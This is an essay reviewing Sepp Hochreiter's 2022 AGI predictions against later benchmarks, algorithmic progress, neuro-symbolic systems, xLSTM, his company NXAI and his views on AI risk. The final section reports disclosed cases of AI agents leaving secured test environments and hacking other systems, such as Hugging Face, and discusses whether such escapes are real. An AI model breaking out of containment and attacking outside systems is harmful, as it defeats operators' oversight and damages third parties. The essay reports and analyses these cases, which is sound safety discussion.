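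People are still far ahead on other measures of efficiency. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, enough to pay for about 1,350 human attempts at a game at the organisation's basic rate of $12.78. Most of that rate pays for people's time. The energy a brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. Hochreiter lists efficiency as a requirement without saying what a system should use less of. Astra meets the requirement if he means actions, and probably fails it if he means energy or training data.

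The games are also much simpler than the real world. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, said on the CBMM panel that no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at planning and interpreting experiments. ARC-AGI-3 requires a small version of this skill, since a player has to act to find out what causes what. But its games have fixed goals and are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect), and a biologist can't count on either.

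### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test that addresses Hochreiter's complaint about deployment more directly. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at high effort.

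That is about 16 times the rate 13 months earlier, but 58.7 percent of the projects still fail. Some of the failures may be close to professional quality, because a result that falls slightly short counts the same as a useless one. A client would still have to check every delivery, since the success rate doesn't show which projects failed. Hochreiter described much the same reason for hesitation in 2022, when the systems could do far less.

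Anthropic's comparison also includes GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 percent. The model that nearly perfected ARC-AGI-3 therefore fails at roughly four out of five freelance projects. This supports Hochreiter's complaint that benchmark scores overstate how well a system will do in practice, but it doesn't show that distribution shift is the cause. Long projects are difficult for a simpler reason. If a project has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, the chance that everything goes right is

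$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

Raising the reliability of each step to 98 percent would bring this to 0.67. Small improvements in reliability can therefore produce large gains on whole projects, which may partly explain why the index rose so quickly. The index covers only work that people can deliver by computer, so it provides no evidence about physical tasks.

### Bigger models or better methods

The improvement since 2022 supports scaling only to the extent that scaling caused it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years came from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were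 among the most capable in the world at release.

Outside estimates also show rapid algorithmic progress. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability level that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

The exact rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about three times a year for 2012 to 2023, but arrives at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Its estimate includes improvements made after pre-training and tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. Part of the difference may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The nature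 of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. If distillation also makes small models cheaper to train, some of the apparent efficiency gain depends on the computation used to train the larger model.

Progress also sped up around the time that developers changed their methods. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

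So what happened does not fit the simplest version of the scaling view, that the same recipe with more computation would be enough. It fits Sutton's version better, because the new methods belong to the two kinds he recommended, learning and search. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning, and a model that tries several approaches before it answers is doing something like search. Both methods also use a lot of computation. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to find out which new ideas work.

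Hochreiter was right that AI needed new methods, but whether it needed the ones he proposed depends partly on what counts as neuro-symbolic.

### Are tool-using models neuro-symbolic?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure deep learning, argues that leading AI systems are already hybrids. A language model that writes and runs a Python program uses a symbolic system for part of the work, because the computer follows the program's explicit rules exactly. On this view, the success of such models is evidence against relying on neural networks alone. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the hypothesis that AI needs only scaling and point to large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

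Hochreiter's group uses the term "neuro-symbolic" in a similarly broad way. Dinu and colleagues call language models a central component of neuro-symbolic systems. They also apply the term to "learning for reasoning", in which a neural network narrows down the possibilities a symbolic system has to search. By that standard AlphaGo is neuro-symbolic, although Sutton treats computer Go as a victory for search and learning.

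Such a broad definition excludes very little. Nearly every modern AI assistant can run code or query a database, and Kautz's classification even includes networks that take in and output symbols. Marcus himself, in Scientific American, calls neuro-symbolic AI "a very large universe". If almost any successful system counts as a hybrid, the prediction that hybrids will succeed can hardly be wrong, and it gives researchers little guidance about what to build.

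The evidence from Astra's games is mixed on what the symbolic part contributes and who designed it. ARC Prize found that the model wrote its notes in its own shorthand for objects, rules and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For the maze game, it wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

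Marcus can point out that the model used symbols when the task required precision. A defender of scaling can answer that no one designed the shorthand or the maze solver for it, and that a general learning method produced both. The 99.9 percent score came from the setup with retained reasoning, so it did not depend on the PRO-LONG programs. Both sides can accept that explicit symbols are useful, but they disagree about whether people need to build them in. The game results support Sutton's view that they don't.

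Mathematical proofs offer a clearer division of labour. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

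$$\text{determinant}=ad-bc,\qquad \text{permanent}=ad+bc.$$

The determinant and the permanent look almost the same, but the determinant has a shortcut for large tables. The proofs show that the permanent has none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Lean requires every step in a formal language and accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. A simple case is the claim that the square of an even number is even. A language model might propose writing the number as 2*k*, so that its square is

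$$(2k)^2=2\,(2k^2).$$

Lean can check that the two sides are equal and that the right-hand side has the form of an even number. The neural part proposes the overall strategy and the intermediate steps, and the symbolic part checks the proof. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but they do not have to trust the model's reasoning.

Lean therefore provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on how reliable the model is, which scaling alone does not provide. It is less clear how much Lean helped to find the proofs. If a model revises its attempts each time Lean rejects a step, Lean helps guide the search. If the model first finds a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then translates it, Lean only confirms the result. Both processes can produce a Lean version, so its existence doesn't show which one was used.

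The roles are also nearly the reverse of those in SymbolicAI's example about Marvin the cat, where the theorem prover did the reasoning. For VP ≠ VNP, the neural networks produced the argument and the symbolic system verified it.

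## Hochreiter's later research and his statements on AGI

Since 2022 Hochreiter has pursued two lines of research. He heads Bilateral AI, a publicly funded Austrian research cluster that combines neural networks with symbolic methods, as the essay recommends. He also develops xLSTM, a neural network meant to perform the same tasks as a transformer with less computation. xLSTM addresses the essay's concerns about efficiency and memory, but it has no symbolic component and so does not follow the essay's main recommendation.

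### Bilateral AI

The cluster joins JKU with the technical universities of Vienna and Graz, the Vienna University of Economics and Business, the University of Klagenfurt and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. It started in early 2025 with €33 million for five years. According to stol.it, a South Tyrolean news site, the Austrian Science Fund pays 60 percent and the participating institutions pay the rest. After a favourable review the cluster can run for ten years, with €70 million in total.

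Thomas Eiter, a computer scientist at TU Wien who co-leads the project, outlined the plans in slides on the FWF cluster. The plans include 35 key researchers, five leaders of young research groups, 60 doctoral students and 15 postdocs. Each doctoral student has one supervisor from symbolic AI and one from machine learning. JKU's *AI Made in Austria*, an account of the launch, lists 46 key researchers, apparently including some junior staff.

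The stated aim is a "Broad AI" with better problem-solving abilities than ChatGPT. At the launch, Hochreiter repeated the essay's complaint about distribution shift. JKU's *Bilateral AI*, which announced the funding, gives examples of what a broad AI might do, such as organising a trip with low carbon emissions or renovating a house cheaply and ecologically.

One of Eiter's example projects connects a language model to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as nodes joined by labelled edges. An edge labelled "won" might lead from Argentina to the 2022 World Cup. In his example, a language model alone names Brazil as the 2022 champion, while the combined system looks up the answer in the graph and names Argentina.

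Eiter lists association and attention as ideas for the connection. If attention covered the graph, the network could presumably learn during training which facts to look up. That would integrate the two more closely than SymbolicAI does, where the language model sends requests to outside tools. But the graph can correct the model only if it contains the fact, and the model still has to understand the question. If the model mistakes a question about the women's tournament for one about the men's, it will retrieve a correct fact about the men's tournament.

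The JKU announcements and Eiter's slides describe the project's aims but not its results. A fair test would ask the same language model the same questions with and without the graph, including some about facts that changed after the model was trained.

### How xLSTM works

LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Learned gates control how much new information enters and how much old information stays. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) lists three weaknesses that helped transformers overtake LSTM: it struggles to revise what it has stored, each memory cell holds only a single number, and training has to go through the sequence step by step.

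xLSTM changes the gates and the memory. The old input gate could not exceed 1, but the new one is exponential, so an important new item can outweigh everything stored before it. In the version that matters most for language models, called mLSTM, each cell holds a whole matrix. The network turns every token into a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, and updates the memory as follows:

$$C_t=f_tC_{t-1}+i_t\,v_tk_t^{\mathsf T},\qquad n_t=f_tn_{t-1}+i_tk_t,\qquad \tilde h_t=\frac{C_tq_t}{\max(|n_t^{\mathsf T}q_t|,\,1)}.$$

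*C* is the memory, *f* the forget gate and *i* the input gate. The vector *n* tracks how much the network has stored, and $\tilde h$ is what the network reads out.

For example, suppose the memory has two rows and two columns, and both gates stay at 1. The network stores the value (2, 5) under the key (1, 0) and the value (4, 1) under the key (0, 1).

1. The memory becomes

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

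2. The query (1, 0) picks out the first column and returns (2, 5), exactly the value stored under that key.
3. The network now stores a third value, (10, 0), under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys. The same query then returns (5, 3.125), a mixture of old and new.
4. If the input gate had been 0.1 for the third item, the query would have returned about (2.45, 4.72), much closer to the original.

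The memory has a fixed size, so the gates have to protect what will matter later. A transformer avoids this problem by keeping the keys and values of all earlier tokens and comparing each new token with every one of them. For a text of *T* tokens, counting each token's comparison with itself, this takes

$$1+2+\dots+T=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and about two million for 2,000. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. xLSTM performs one update of the same size per token, so doubling the length only doubles the work.

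The memory xLSTM needs does not grow with the length of the text. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives its size as (*d*² + *d*)·*b* bits per layer, where *d* is the width of the memory and *b* is the number of bits per entry. In xLSTM 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the memory matrices take up about 134 megabytes.

mLSTM also removes the connections that made each step of an LSTM wait for the previous step's output, so training can process many tokens at once. This has a price. Pöppel and colleagues argue that these connections let a network track a changing state, such as the whereabouts of characters in a long story, better than a transformer can. They kept them in a second type of cell, sLSTM, but xLSTM 7B uses only mLSTM cells.

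The essay recommended a Hopfield memory. Pöppel and colleagues acknowledge that attention and modern Hopfield networks can separate stored items better than xLSTM, but with computation that grows quadratically with sequence length. xLSTM therefore gives up some of the retrieval ability Hochreiter valued in 2022 in return for the efficiency he also wanted.

In his slides *Closing the Gap Between Recurrent and In-Context Learning*, Hochreiter also faults transformers for comparing tokens only in pairs, which he says rules out abstractions that combine more elements. This objection is weaker than the one about the computation they require, because transformers stack many layers, and later layers compare tokens that already carry information from many others.

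### How it compares with transformers

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of xLSTM and transformers in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with 80 million to seven billion parameters, on the same kind of web text. For the same amount of computation, xLSTM predicted unseen text better at every scale they tried. This is probably because its memory needs less computation, which leaves more for the rest of the network, so the best xLSTM for a given amount of computation is larger than the best transformer.

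xLSTM was also faster in use. With a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, it produced its first token in 30 to 50 percent less time than a transformer of the same size. For each later token, the largest xLSTM took less time than the smallest transformer. With short prompts there was little difference, as expected, because a transformer's attention computation, which grows quadratically with prompt length, is still small.

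Beck and colleagues measured prediction error and speed, not performance on tasks. Their transformers followed the design of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and they did not test designs that mix attention with xLSTM. Their largest training run used 8.5 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan gives as an upper limit for most Claude models of 2026. The advantage may continue at that scale, but they did not test it there.

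In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) report performance on tasks. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks and, separately, scores on the mathematics benchmark, where 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Type | Average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM 7B | recurrent | 0.260 | 0.036 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | recurrent | 0.290 | 0.039 |
| Zamba2-7B | recurrent with attention | 0.336 | 0.114 |
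| Llama-2-7B | transformer | 0.241 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | 0.275 | 0.042 |
| DCLM-7B | transformer | 0.282 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | transformer | 0.379 | 0.165 |

The team calls xLSTM 7B's results comparable to those of similar-sized models. That is true for some of the transformers, but Qwen2.5-7B scores much higher. Differences in training data probably explain much of that gap. DCLM-7B is a fairer comparison because it comes from the project that assembled xLSTM 7B's training data, and it scores slightly higher than xLSTM 7B. xLSTM saves time and memory on long texts, but these scores are not evidence that it reasons better.

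### NXAI and Hochreiter's commercial interest

Hochreiter has a commercial interest in alternatives to transformers because he founded NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. Three of the five people who wrote the scaling comparison, including Hochreiter, worked there. Digitalisation World's *AI innovation hub launches in Europe* dates the founding to December 2023 and names the company builder Netural X and PIERER Digital Holding as co-founders. According to JKU's *AI Made in Europe*, the original plan was to test and refine a European large language model.

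The emphasis has since moved to industry. In his interview with Klein, *Sepp Hochreiter on building Europe’s AI future*, Hochreiter describes small, efficient models that run on machines and robots and work with time series, or measurements taken over time. NXAI's main model of this kind is TiRex.

A shortage of public money also led to NXAI. In *KI-Professor Hochreiter*, an interview in the Austrian newspaper *Kurier* (Ertl, 2026), Hochreiter confirmed that he had asked for €60 million to €100 million for his university institute and did not get it. NXAI put €20 million into computing power. In May 2026 the French company Mistral AI took over Emmi AI, a start-up whose whole team had come from NXAI, and paid mostly in shares. Hochreiter said that "we", presumably NXAI, now hold shares in Mistral. Mistral builds large language models, so his financial interests are no longer only in alternatives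 to them.

### What he has said about AGI

Hochreiter made his clearest statement on AGI when Bilateral AI launched in early 2025. According to stol.it, he said that a broad AI could not match human abilities, and that matching them would require an artificial general intelligence, which was still a good way off. He gave no date for AGI and defined it only by comparison with human abilities.

The remark makes it fairly clear that, at least since 2025, Hochreiter has used "broad AI" to mean a stage below AGI, although the essay's definition covers "any cognitive task". In his slides, Eiter also places broad AI between narrow systems and human-level general AI, and credits the term to Chollet.

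Hochreiter thought AGI was distant because chatbots could not think logically and had no knowledge of the world. He said they had no sense that a tree exists in reality and not just as a string of letters, and that a self-driving car could not tell that a plastic bag was safe to drive over because it did not understand that anything the wind can carry must be light. A February 2025 podcast covered similar topics, and according to the episode description in Metacast's *Sepp Hochreiter* (2025), he considers reasoning a critical missing piece of current AI.

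His claim about logic now looks wrong, given the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. His complaint about physical understanding is harder to dismiss on that evidence, since a proof requires no knowledge of physical objects such as plastic bags. His estimate that AGI was a good way off concerned the systems of early 2025 and does not apply unchanged to those of late 2026.

### Forgetting, small models and Europe

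In March 2025, The Japan Times carried a Bloomberg profile that describes Hochreiter's interest in teaching AI models to forget efficiently, with far less money and computing power than OpenAI or Mistral use. The profile contrasts this with a belief that a model must review its entire dataset before it can produce new insights. That description is imprecise, because a transformer in use goes back over the text in its context, not its training data. Hochreiter's xLSTM uses a forget gate to avoid this.

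This interest in memory and efficiency follows directly from the essay, as does his belief in a European opportunity, though his reasons for that belief have changed. In the essay he based it on combining neural and symbolic AI. By 2025 he based it on small specialised models for industry, which, he said in German, "don't have to know everything about Goethe". Such models are narrow AI in the essay's terms, so part of his commercial work runs against its aim. TiRex is a partial exception. Hochreiter told Ertl that the model had seen so many time series that it could predict how a new one would continue, and he gave train delays and warehouse stock as examples. If so, it can apply what it has learned to many subjects, but only to time series data.

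Others are also looking for a European route. Science|Business reports that several European funders are backing alternatives to large language models, and that some people expect Europe to benefit because its scientists are more sceptical of them. Hochreiter's own experience shows how hard it is to build companies on such alternatives. In August 2026 NXAI was struggling to raise €50 million in Europe, while American investors told him to ask for 500 million. His staff were leaving for Meta, Amazon and Google.

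### Robots and episodic memory

On 17 August 2026 Hochreiter gave a lecture on what he calls the third phase of AI. According to the abstract in Maier's *Recording available* (2026), AI began with basic research, moved on to scaling up models and data, and is now entering industry, machines and robots. In his slides, *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence*, Hochreiter compares this with the steam engine, which was also invented, then scaled up, then used in industry.

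He argues in the lecture that a robot needs working memory to hold the current situation and episodic memory to hold past experience, so that it can recognise a familiar context and adapt. A warehouse robot, for example, needs working memory to know which shelf it has just emptied and episodic memory to recall that the floor by the loading door was slippery the last time it rained.

General-purpose language models can already control robots to some extent. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way if the episodes were independent, but it is probably wider because there were only ten tasks.

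The result shows that a model not built specifically for robots can control one, at least in simulation. It provides little evidence about episodic memory. If each episode starts afresh, even a robot with an excellent memory would have no past experience to draw on. The 39 failures could also have come from poor balance, bad planning or misjudged distances. To test Hochreiter's claim, researchers would have to run the same robot in the same building for weeks, with and without a record of earlier days.

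The evidence for working memory is stronger. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning state, though that result is not evidence for xLSTM over a transformer.

### His views on AI risk

In an interview published in the Austrian business magazine *trend* on 25 August 2026, Hochreiter told Judex (2026, *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*) that nearly all the familiar fears about AI were unfounded. He does accept that AI can shut people in a bubble of their own prejudices, manipulate them and influence elections. He also fears a monopoly of American and Chinese companies, whose chatbots could displace European culture because they learn largely from American texts. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

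Hochreiter supports regulation, which he compares to traffic rules, but wants people to become familiar with AI first. He has long criticised the EU's AI Act for its vague definitions. He says that defining AI as a system that computes an output from an input could include a sine function. He also objects to defining general-purpose AI by a threshold of 10²³ training operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training xLSTM 7B took about 9.7 × 10²² operations, just under that threshold.

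Hochreiter entirely rejects the fear that AI will cause human extinction. He argues that AI is a technology like the car, which does only what people have taught it and has no will of its own, so any killing is done by people. None of this follows from the essay, and the claim that AI does only what it was taught fits badly with it. Nobody taught a vision network to read a taped stop sign as a speed limit. Failures of the kind criticized in the essay can do harm whether or not the system has a will.

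Even if Hochreiter is right that current AI lacks important abilities, it may not be safe. A system can fall well short of AGI and still be good enough at one thing, such as breaking into computers, to cause serious damage.

Judex asked him about such a case, in which OpenAI's agents had left a secured environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hochreiter called it "purely a PR stunt" and said that nothing had broken out by itself. He argued that someone must have written a prompt and left a route to the internet open. If the prompt asked for every possible way to reach a result, he said, the system would list them, and a computer could carry them out without any information that the system was supposed to stay confined.

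Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Such an intrusion is no less real if a company discloses it for publicity. Hochreiter's explanation describes much of what worries safety researchers. The agent he imagines has a goal and access to a computer but no wish to escape, and the person who wrote the prompt did not think to forbid the harmful route.
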